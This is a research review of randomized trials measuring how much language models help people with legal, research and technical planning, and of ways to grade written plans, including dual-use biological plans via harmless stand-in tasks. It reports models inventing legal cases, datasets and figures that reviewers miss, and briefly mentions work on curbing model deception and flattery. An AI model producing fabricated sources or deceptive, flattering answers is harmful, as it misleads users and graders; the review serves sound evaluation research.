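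Using GPT-4 did not make people better at judging what it could do. After the tasks, Wiles and colleagues asked both arms how likely it was to answer various questions correctly, including some beyond its abilities, such as choosing the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe. The control arm was far too optimistic about the questions GPT-4 could not handle, and the assisted arm was 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the control arm. A few hours with a model may leave a novice less inclined to check its work.

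### Law students and invented cases

Fabrications can be counted directly in legal work because lawyers support their arguments with court decisions that anyone can look up. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with upper-level law students (127, according to the dataset listing *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*). The students did six legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analyzing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit). They worked with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources.

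The quality of the students' work improved significantly with both Vincent AI and o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. Earlier research had not found a significant improvement with GPT-4. Both tools also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with significant gains of between 50% and 130%. The students' analysis was deeper with o1-preview, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations (invented cases and facts).

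Schwarcz and colleagues credit only Vincent AI with avoiding extra fabrications, which implies that o1-preview did worse on that point, even though it deepened the analysis. They suggest that combining retrieval with a reasoning model could give better results than either alone. Better analysis and more reliable sources are separate benefits, so a single quality grade could hide a loss in one if the other improved.

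This finding depends on comparison with the arm without AI, because students working on their own can also misquote a case or cite one that does not support their point.

Without retrieval, a model asked for a supporting case relies on patterns it learned in training, and may produce a plausible name and citation for a case that doesn't exist. A retrieval tool searches a collection of legal sources and gives the model the passages it finds along with the user's question, so that the model can base its answer on them. This makes the model less likely to invent a source and gives the user a real document to check.

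But a real source can still be the wrong one, and the remaining errors may be harder to find than an invented case.

| Error in a legal memo | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Searching for its name |
| The case exists but does not support the claim | Reading the case |
| A later court has overruled the case | Checking later decisions |
| The memo leaves out the most important case | Knowing the field, or repeating the search |

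A grader who only confirms that each case exists would catch the first error and miss the others. Retrieval could then reduce detected errors by more than it reduces actual errors. The last error in the table is an omission, which can happen because the search didn't find the case or the model didn't use it.

Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that lawyers who use AI should be compared with similar lawyers who don't, rather than AI alone with perfection. Uplift trials make the same kind of comparison, because a model that invents some cases could still help its users on balance if they catch most of the inventions and benefit from the rest of its output.

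Revising with a model can also make a user's work worse. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's summary of an interview with Schwarcz, notes that stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work, and suggests fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI as reasons. In Amazon's trial, some participants who revised their own plans with a model may likewise have replaced a sound step with a worse one, and a grader who saw only the final plan would not know.

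### From memos to technical plans

The 19-point average drop in correctness among BCG's consultants does not show how often models mislead people today. The researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, and far better models have since replaced GPT-4. A current model might well detect the clues in the interviews. The models in the other two trials are also out of date, so the size of the gains in data science and the rate of invented legal cases don't apply to current models either.

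The weak relationship between ratings and correctness is more likely to persist, because it depends on the graders as well as the model. With a better model, fewer memos should be wrong, but the wrong ones could be just as well written, and harder to catch if the model makes only subtle mistakes.

BCG's consultants were working in their own profession on a problem like those the firm uses in job interviews, and many still followed bad advice. Novices planning a technical project would be less likely to recognize bad advice. But consultants write memos for a living, so if GPT-4 could raise the ratings of their prose, it might raise those of less practiced writers even more.

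The data-science trial is closer to technical planning, because the participants lacked the skill and one early mistake could spoil the result. But Sack and colleagues point out that most of the consultants clean data with other tools and knew what the right output should look like. A novice who has never worked in a laboratory doesn't know what a correct protocol looks like, and can't run a model's protocol to check for error messages. Errors should therefore go unnoticed more often in a written laboratory plan than in a program.

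Retrieval should help with technical plans too, because the model can draw on a real protocol instead of inventing one. But the AI agents that Poon and colleagues tested often added unsupported material even when they had the right documents. Technical details are also harder to check than legal citations. A grader can find out in a minute that a court case does not exist, but a wrong temperature in a plan may appear in a real protocol for a different material, so finding the mistake takes someone who knows that the two materials need different treatment.

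## Research proposals rated first and then carried out

Often the only way to find out whether a research idea works is to try it. Three researchers at Stanford University had other researchers carry out ideas from a language model and from human experts. Reviewers who read only the proposals preferred the model's ideas, but that preference disappeared after the ideas were carried out.

### Ratings of the proposals

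Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 experts in natural language processing (the study of software that handles human language) for one research idea each. All the ideas were about prompting, or better ways to word or structure requests to a language model. Each proposal followed a template that included a step-by-step experiment plan.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them against each other. The researchers took 49 of its top-ranked ideas, and one researcher also picked a second set of 49 by hand. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI proposals from the human ones.

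Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals blind, on scales from 1 to 10. They gave the model's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be chance.

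The reviewers often disagreed. When the researchers used half of them to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so an idea could score well with reviewers who doubted that anyone could carry it out.

### Ratings of the finished work

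In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, 19 from humans and 24 from the model. The researchers chose their topics but were randomly assigned an idea within them, without learning its source. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again blind.

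| Average rating | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished | Extra decline for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

Si and colleagues tested the extra decline by averaging the reviews of each idea, subtracting its proposal rating from its finished rating, and comparing the two groups with t-tests. All four differences were significant after a correction for testing several measures, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025.

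The finished AI projects scored lower than the human ones on every measure, but none of the gaps was significant when each idea counted once. Most were significant when each review counted separately, but that method overstates the evidence because several reviews cover the same project. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it does not establish that they were worse.

Some of the decline may have been luck in the first ratings. The AI ideas that people carried out initially led by 1.17 points in expected effectiveness. Across all the ideas in the first study, the lead was only 0.38 points for AI ideas the model selected and 0.47 for those the researcher selected. If the difference was luck, new reviewers rating the same proposals would have found a lead 0.7 to 0.8 points smaller. That would still leave about a point of the AI ideas' extra decline unexplained. Luck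 explains very little of the fall in novelty, because the lead in novelty was about the same as in the first study.

Proposal ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Reviewers gave one human proposal, for a system that makes a model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, a 4 for expected effectiveness, and the finished project got a 7. If graders in a planning trial were this bad at telling good plans from bad ones, S − F would be close to zero.

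### What the proposals' readers missed

The reviewers of the proposals had no results, so some assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". The reviewers of the finished work could see, for example, that an elaborate method for producing empathetic answers did little better than a basic prompt for empathy. A plan can rest on an idea that does not work even if it contains no omissions, vague steps, fabrications or quantitative errors.

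The reviewers of the finished papers also criticized the experiments much more than the first reviewers did. They pointed out missing comparisons with established methods, unusual measures of success and high computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

The people who carried out the ideas had to record every change they made to the plan, and some of these show what kinds of errors the proposals contained.

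| Kind of error | Example from an AI proposal | Example from a human proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No comparison with simply prompting a language model | No comparison with several recent methods |
| Vague step | No wording for the prompt that rates how relevant a passage is | Steps of a translation method without the actual prompts |
| Fabrication | A dataset that does not exist, according to the person who looked for it | – |
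| Quantitative error | – | – |

The dataset was called Moral Scenarios. MMLU, a widely used test, has a section with that name, so the model may have garbled a real source instead of inventing one. Either way, a reader would have had to search for the dataset to notice the problem.

Other mistakes in the AI proposals do not fit neatly into the four kinds. One proposal relied on two real datasets that lacked the speaker information the experiment needed. Another included a comparison that requires access to a model's inner workings, which users of commercial models don't have. Both choices look specific and reasonable in a written proposal.

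Human and AI ideas needed about the same number of changes (2.9 and 3.1 per project), but the kinds of changes differed. The table groups the counts from Si and colleagues.

| Changes per project | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in or adjusting prompts and settings | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Changing datasets, measures or the use of human judges | 0.84 | 1.54 |

This roughly fits the hypothesis. The human experts more often left details open, while the model more often named something specific that somebody then replaced. But the evidence is weak because the groups are small and the categories are loose. For example, some of the dataset changes only added a dataset to a sound plan. Reviewers in the first study also often complained that AI proposals were vague, so the model left details open too.

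In six of the AI projects and none of the human ones, the proposal called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used software instead to save time and money. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal praised its plan to consult native speakers of several languages, which proved too expensive to carry out, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticized the lack of human judgment. Leaving out these six ideas does not shrink the extra decline on any measure.

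The fall in novelty scores is odd, because carrying out an idea does not make it less original. The second group of reviewers may have checked more carefully, since they spent an average of 53 minutes on each review, compared with 32 for the first group. Plagiarism is another possible reason. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) reports significant levels of it in research documents written by language models, including some that had passed expert review. A copied idea is a hidden error, and reviewers can rate it highly for novelty until someone finds the original.

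### How well this tests the grading of plans

The comparison is stronger evidence than most of the planning trials offer, because reviewers graded the same ideas twice, first on paper and again after someone had tried them. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI ideas went to worse researchers. Chatbot prose probably does not explain the high first ratings either, because all the proposals had the same style. But the AI proposals were almost a third longer, and reviewers may have given credit for the additional detail.

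The AI ideas' ratings may have fallen more after the ideas were carried out than the ratings of a novice's assisted plan would. Si and colleagues chose their ranking method because, of those they tried, it best predicted which papers a conference had accepted. It therefore favored ideas that look good to reviewers, and the best-looking of 200 ideas will often look better than it is. A novice who accepts a chatbot's first plan does not select in this way.

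The human ideas came from experts, and their ratings barely fell after the ideas were carried out, except on the overall score. Ratings of novices' ideas might fall much more, which would shrink the difference between the arms, or they might start so low that they could not fall much further.

The people who carried out the ideas could repair the experiments but not change the central method. Since they could replace a missing dataset, the finished projects were probably better than the plans as written. Si and colleagues also excluded one idea because it was so vague that the person assigned to it would have had to invent the method. A planning trial would have to count that plan as a failure.

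The results may depend on who does the work, too. People with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas, although reviewers rated the code equally good and found both groups about equally faithful to the proposals. Later experiments with AI agents give mixed evidence:

- In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet successfully ran 84% of its own ideas on one task, but GPT-5 managed only 42% of the same ideas.
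- In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 carried out each other's ideas as well as their own. For 58 of 66 ideas, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other.

Both findings can be true if the executor mainly affects whether an idea runs at all. Precise ideas gave the same result whichever model carried them out, while open-ended ones left more to the executor. The result of a vague plan therefore reflects the skill of the person who follows it as well as the person who wrote it.

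No novice worked with the model in either Stanford study. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) came closer. In that study, 35 student teams wrote one-page research proposals, some with AI and some without. Human reviewers' ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.04 on a 5-point scale, but GPT-4.1 gave an overall score of at least 4 to 94% of the assisted proposals and 76% of the others. A trial graded only by GPT-4.1 would therefore have found a benefit that human reviewers did not see. But the two groups mostly worked on different questions, and nobody carried out the proposals, so we can't tell from the study which graders were right.

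### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now long out of date. Later studies have repeated parts of the comparison with newer models, but none of those described here rated both human and AI proposals and then carried them out.

The closest study is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers for reducing faults in language models, such as deception and flattery, and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop methods for the same purpose. They used benchmarks rather than reviewers to judge how well each method worked. For all seven faults that the human ideas addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

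The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. Each human idea got one attempt, while the agents could learn from their results. The agents' best method was also the highest-scoring of about 150. The study shows that a newer model can find methods that work when it can test them, but a novice with a written plan usually has no such feedback. The human ideas also often failed, and for three of the seven faults, none of them both reduced the fault and preserved the model's general abilities.

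With newer models, reviewers no longer consistently prefer AI proposals to human work. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), experts rated 32 one-page plans blind and found the models' plans comparable to the human ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that reviewers rated AI proposals 11 points below human papers from 2026. The reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so any dislike of AI work could have lowered the ratings, though they also wrongly suspected 39% of the human papers. The human papers also had an advantage because researchers had presumably tried the ideas before publishing them.

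The newer studies also disagree about where AI research falls short. In *IdeaTaste* the gap is mainly in execution. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compares AI-generated economics papers with human ones, finds a gap of 2.2 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.9 in execution.

The automated graders tested in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) did not reliably predict which research ideas would work. Off-the-shelf models such as o3 did no better than chance at choosing the more effective of two ideas, and a system built for the purpose was right 63.6% of the time in one test.

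## Grading methods that record each kind of error

The Stanford researchers learned how their proposals would turn out only because 43 people spent about 100 hours each carrying them out. There is rarely time for that in a planning trial, and nobody can carry out a weapons plan to check it. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a sound causal result on a poorly chosen measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question". But graders can get much more information from a written plan than a single score.

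### What raters overlook in plausible text

Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten scientists to check a model's answers about the scientists' own papers. When reading freely, only one noticed invented citation information, apparently by chance, after seeing mistakes in their own name. When the scientists went through the answers again with a checklist of error types, eight found invented citation information, according to a table in the paper, although the text names only five. Nobody found any more invented numbers. There may have been none left, but a checklist also only reminds people to look at a number, and they still have to work out whether it is right. The free reading always came first, so some of the improvement could be due to reading the answers twice. The model was also small and is now old.

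In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers rated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, regardless of the references' quality. One question in the last round asked about changes made by a UNESCO charter that did not exist. Gemini correctly said the charter did not exist but listed changes anyway, and none of the raters reported the contradiction. The raters belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the experiment, so ordinary graders might do worse.

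Neither study included answers written by people, so we can't tell whether the raters would have missed fewer errors in unaided work. Oliveira and colleagues' raters confused correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency, and often seemed to score an overall impression. That may be harder to do on a form that asks for specific errors.

### Seven methods and their costs

The table gives rough estimates of the extra expert time needed for a trial with 100 plans.

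| Method | Problem it addresses | Extra time | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of every error | One total hides different errors | 400 hours | Anthropic counted critical failures in both arms, but published no breakdown by type |
| Recalculation and source checks | Hidden errors | 80 hours | A trial with law students looked for invented cases |
| Plans with planted faults | False-pass rates that differ between arms | 400 hours | Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in an AI's plans, but to test its users |
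| Rewriting in one style | Fluent or recognizable prose | 25 hours | Si and colleagues did this with research proposals |
| Discussion after independent scoring | Flaws that only one grader notices | 900 hours | RAND's 2024 study |
| Repair estimates | Near misses and hopeless plans both count as failures | 50 hours | No planning trial appears to have used them |
| Carrying out a harmless equivalent | Anything graders miss on paper | 10,000 hours | Active Site had novices do laboratory work, but did not grade written plans |

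The estimates assume that two graders each spend two hours on a plan, and that ten values or sources are checked per plan, at five minutes each. They also assume that checking a rewritten plan takes 15 minutes and estimating repairs takes half an hour. The figure for discussion comes from RAND, whose eight graders met for two days to discuss about 14 plans. The figure for carrying out plans is based on the Stanford average.

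Researchers can grade every plan in the usual way and apply the expensive methods only to a random sample from each arm. The sample has to be random because graders who choose which plans to recheck will probably choose the ones that look suspicious.

### A grading sheet for two plans

In an error record, graders list each error separately, with its type, its severity and how they found it. How they found it shows whether the error was visible or hidden. Researchers can later use the chat logs to add whether the error came from the model or the participant. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends treating observations of volunteers using the model as a main result. The Los Alamos researchers who ran the study were surprised by how much they learned from these observations.

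Which kinds of error get recorded depends on who grades the answers. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues labeled the errors in 68 answers, they came up with 49 different labels. The scientists and the model developer had 20 of these in common, 15 came only from the scientists, and 14 came only from the developer.

Suppose two novices plan how to water 40 tomato plants in a school greenhouse with stored rainwater during a two-week holiday. The unaided novice puts the tank on a stand so the water runs down to the plants. The assisted novice leaves the tank on the ground and uses a solar pump. The rubric gives one point each for the daily amount of water, the size of the tank, the way of moving the water, a filter, a timer and a way to hold the drippers in place. The repair time is how long a competent person would need to correct the plan on paper.

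| Plan | Entry | Kind of error | Severity | How the grader found it | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | "A big tank" | Vague step | Minor | Reading | 15 minutes |
| Unaided | No filter | Omission | Critical | Reading | 30 minutes |
| Unaided | No timer | Omission | Critical | Reading | 45 minutes |
| Assisted | A 460-liter tank | Quantitative error | Minor | Redoing the calculation | 15 minutes |
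| Assisted | Invented flow rate for the pump | Fabrication | Critical | Looking up the pump | 6 hours |
| Assisted | Nothing to hold the drippers in place | Omission | Minor | Reading | 15 minutes |

Both plans correctly allow one liter per plant per day, or 560 liters in total. The assisted plan's tank would run dry two and a half days early, and the plants would probably survive. The unassisted plan's missing timer is a much worse error, because a full tank would be empty in seven hours if each dripper releases two liters an hour. The assisted plan has a timer, but the real pump is too weak to get water to the plants.

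| Summary | Unaided plan | Assisted plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points if nobody checks the values | 3 | 5 | Assisted |
| Points after checking | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Critical failures | 2 | 1 | Assisted |
| Repair time | 1.5 hours | 6.5 hours | Unaided |

Neither plan would keep the plants alive, so the two would also tie on a count of workable plans. Someone with a knowledgeable friend would do better with the unaided plan, because the friend could fix it in an afternoon. The assisted plan does better on the count of critical failures only because the missing filter and the useless pump are weighted equally. Researchers should choose their main measure before they see the results, or they could pick whichever one gives the answer they expected.

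### Checking numbers and sources

A checker who has not seen the grades can list the numbers and references in a plan, draw some at random, and work out or look up each one. It helps to sort the results into three groups: values that have a source or valid calculation, values that are correct but have neither, and values that are wrong. Only wrong values can make a plan fail, but the unsupported but correct values show how often the writer or model was guessing.

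The checker should treat both arms alike. If checkers examine only assisted plans, they will find wrong numbers only in assisted plans.

Random checks can also miss a fatal error. If a plan has 40 values and one is fatally wrong, a grader who checks ten at random will find it only a quarter of the time. It is therefore better to check every value that could ruin the plan and sample the rest.

### Planted faults and a common style

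Researchers can plant faults in plans to test how well graders catch them. They start with a sound plan and write two versions, one terse like an unaided novice's and one long and polished like a chatbot's. They put the same fault in both, mix them with the real plans, and show each grader only one version. If graders pass the polished version more often, its style is misleading them.

This comparison isolates the effect of style, but the plans in each arm may also contain different kinds of fault. To estimate each arm's actual false-pass rate, the researchers have to plant faults in roughly the same proportions as the arm's real ones, which they can take from the error record. They can then use the rates to correct the measured uplift. With 50 faulty plans in each style and false-pass rates of 2% and 25%, the estimated difference would be 23 percentage points, give or take about 13. That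 is precise enough to detect a large bias but not a small one.

Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Graders who know that some faults are planted may read more carefully than usual, so the researchers should plant them throughout the trial and not tell graders how many there are.

Rewriting all the plans in one style addresses the same bias with less effort. A lighter version is to remove only the formatting. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) removed formatting markers and information about length from 120 interview transcripts before psychiatrists graded them, though graders could still recognize a chatbot by its wording. The study also excluded graders who had recently published on AI in psychiatry, in case they had strong expectations.

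Full rewriting hides the original wording but can change the plan. A language model asked to tidy up "a big tank" might write "a 600-liter tank", which would fill a gap in the unaided plan and shrink the measured uplift. The model could also introduce a new mistake. Someone should compare each rewritten plan with the original and restore any gaps that the rewrite filled.

Rewriting leaves some clues, such as the extra length of the AI proposals in the Stanford study. It also doesn't make invented values easier to detect, because a false flow rate is just as plausible in plain prose.

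### Comparing what graders found

Discussion among graders lowered RAND's scores by more than the overall difference between the study's arms. Researchers should therefore keep the scores from before and after graders confer, and report both for each arm.

Lists of errors make the discussion more useful, because graders can compare what they found as well as how they scored it. The lists also allow an estimate of how many errors everyone missed. If one grader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of them are the same, the estimated total is

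> N = a·b / c

Ecologists use this formula to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one grader finds six errors in a plan and the other finds five, with three in common. Together they have found eight different errors. The formula estimates a total of ten (6 × 5 ÷ 3), so about two are still undetected.

The formula assumes that the graders work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Hidden errors violate the second assumption. If neither grader looks up references, neither will list the invented ones, and the estimate will be too low. The shortfall would be larger in the arm with more hidden errors. Using graders with different specialties and having at least one of them check sources would reduce this problem.

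### Automated graders

Language models could do much of this grading at very little cost, but early versions had trouble with the kinds of error that matter here. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a grader that the UK's AI Security Institute built for long scientific plans. One harmless test task was to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants.

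The grader gives each plan two scores. The end-to-end score runs from 0 to 10 and stops rising at the first level whose requirements the plan does not meet. A score below 5 means something essential is missing. The other score gives partial credit for every requirement the plan meets. For example, two plans that lack the same component might both score 2 end to end, but their partial-credit scores would differ if one plan would have scored 3 with that component and the other 8.

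When experts regraded a small sample of plans that the grader had rated feasible, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. Vague steps were a common fault. For example, the rubric required plans to name the vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene), but many described only a generic one. This goes against the hypothesis in two ways, because models wrote the vague steps and the grader accepted them.

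The 70% figure is not a false-pass rate, because some plans may still have scored 5 or more after the experts lowered their scores, and the experts did not check the plans that the grader rejected. Pencharz and colleagues also question whether naming the vector makes success more likely. If it doesn't, the rubric was too strict and the grader's leniency did little harm.

The grader also could not check facts, and it occasionally gave credit for information that was not in the plan. It marked down valid methods that the rubric did not list, which could lower the scores of whichever arm proposed more unusual methods.

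In RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues also tested an automated grader, using it to score laboratory instructions written by 11 language models. Preliminary tests suggested that it matched human experts, but the researchers call for a more rigorous study of its accuracy. They also say that the order of steps and the clarity of instructions are difficult to capture in a rubric, so such a grader might do poorly at recording vague steps.

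*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to set up RAND's graders. One test used 48 answers about biology techniques that three biologists with doctorates had scored. Given the whole rubric at once, GPT-4.1 differed from the experts by an average of 12% of the scale, compared with 19% for three non-experts. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the non-experts shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between graders. GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16, while each non-expert took about four hours and cost $240.

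Dev and colleagues also had the models judge one rubric item at a time, which is closer to an error record. This cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error from 26% to 16%, but GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 12% to 14%. Separate judgments show where a plan went wrong, but they don't necessarily make the total more accurate.

These results provide little evidence about bias between the arms of a trial. An average error in the total score does not show which kinds of mistake the grader missed. All 48 answers came from the same language model, so the test can't show whether the grader is equally accurate on people's writing. Dev and colleagues note that language models can favor long text and their own output, and either bias could inflate measured uplift.

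GPT-4.1 and the models behind the institute's grader are now out of date. A current model with a search engine and a calculator could look up references and redo calculations, which would remove one of the main weaknesses. Researchers would still need to compare its grades with experts' grades in each arm separately, and experts are expensive. To test an automated judge for *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), researchers paid experts £150 each time they ranked three or six attempts by AI agents. An expert who did eight rankings earned £1,450, including bonuses.

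### How much repair does a plan need?

Repair time distinguishes a plan with one missing part from a plan that rests on a mistaken idea. It would be especially useful in trials like Anthropic's, where every plan had at least one critical failure. A model that cut the median repair time from 200 hours to 20 would provide an important benefit even if every plan still failed.

Some plans are beyond repair, and assigning them very long repair times would distort the average. Graders could cap repair time at the time an expert would need to write a new plan, since nobody would spend longer than that on repairs. They could instead report the share of plans that an expert could fix within a day.

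The estimates are judgments, and graders can't include repair time for errors they haven't noticed. They may also think of different repairs. In the greenhouse example, one grader might look for a stronger pump, a larger solar panel and a battery, and estimate six hours. Another might drop the pump and put the tank on a stand, which takes 45 minutes to plan. With the second repair, the assisted plan would need 1.25 hours of repairs in total and would score better than the unaided one. Researchers can test the estimates by having experts repair a sample of plans and recording how long it takes.

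A harder objection is that a capable model could repair the plan it helped write. The participant might only have to ask it to check the pump. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomized study in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 research papers. They recovered from obstacles better when they worked with an AI agent, but the study had no verified right answers, so it doesn't show that their results were correct.

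Repair time should therefore reflect the help each arm would have. Researchers could give assisted participants another session with the model to look for faults, give control participants the same time with only the internet, and have experts estimate the repairs still needed. Using the model to repair both arms' plans would give the control arm the help whose effect the trial measures. A second session may still leave the worst errors in place, because a novice who doesn't suspect the pump won't ask about it, and the model may repeat its mistake.

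### Carrying out a harmless equivalent

The most direct check is to give both arms a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and have a technician follow the resulting plans. The technician should do exactly what each plan specifies and record every point where that is impossible, because skilled people tend to fix small mistakes without thinking, and an unrecorded fix would make a bad plan look workable. When a plan fails, the researchers can supply the correct step and let the technician continue.

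This differs from the Active Site trial, in which the novices did the laboratory work themselves. Hong and colleagues could not separate the models' effect on a single task from the effects of the task's difficulty, its timing and which participants had completed its prerequisite tasks. If the same technicians carry out plans from both arms, differences in manual skill matter much less, but the method does not measure whether a novice could do the work. It also leaves out the trial and error of real science, a limitation that Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge in their own written tasks.

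Harmless tasks may not match dangerous ones, and the mismatch could bias measured uplift in either direction. A language model was probably trained on more published instructions for common harmless procedures, so it may invent less when describing them. But participants in the control arm can find those instructions too, which would reduce the measured uplift. Graders can look for a mismatch by recording errors the same way on both tasks and comparing the kinds of error in each.

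Even a harmless task that imperfectly matches the dangerous one can help researchers check the graders. If experts grade the harmless plans on paper before technicians carry them out, researchers can see how often the experts passed plans that failed and rejected plans that worked. Researchers could use those rates to correct the grades of the dangerous plans if the experts judge both tasks about equally well. The rates would be imprecise unless technicians carried out many plans. With 20 unworkable plans in an arm, an estimated false-pass rate of 25% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.
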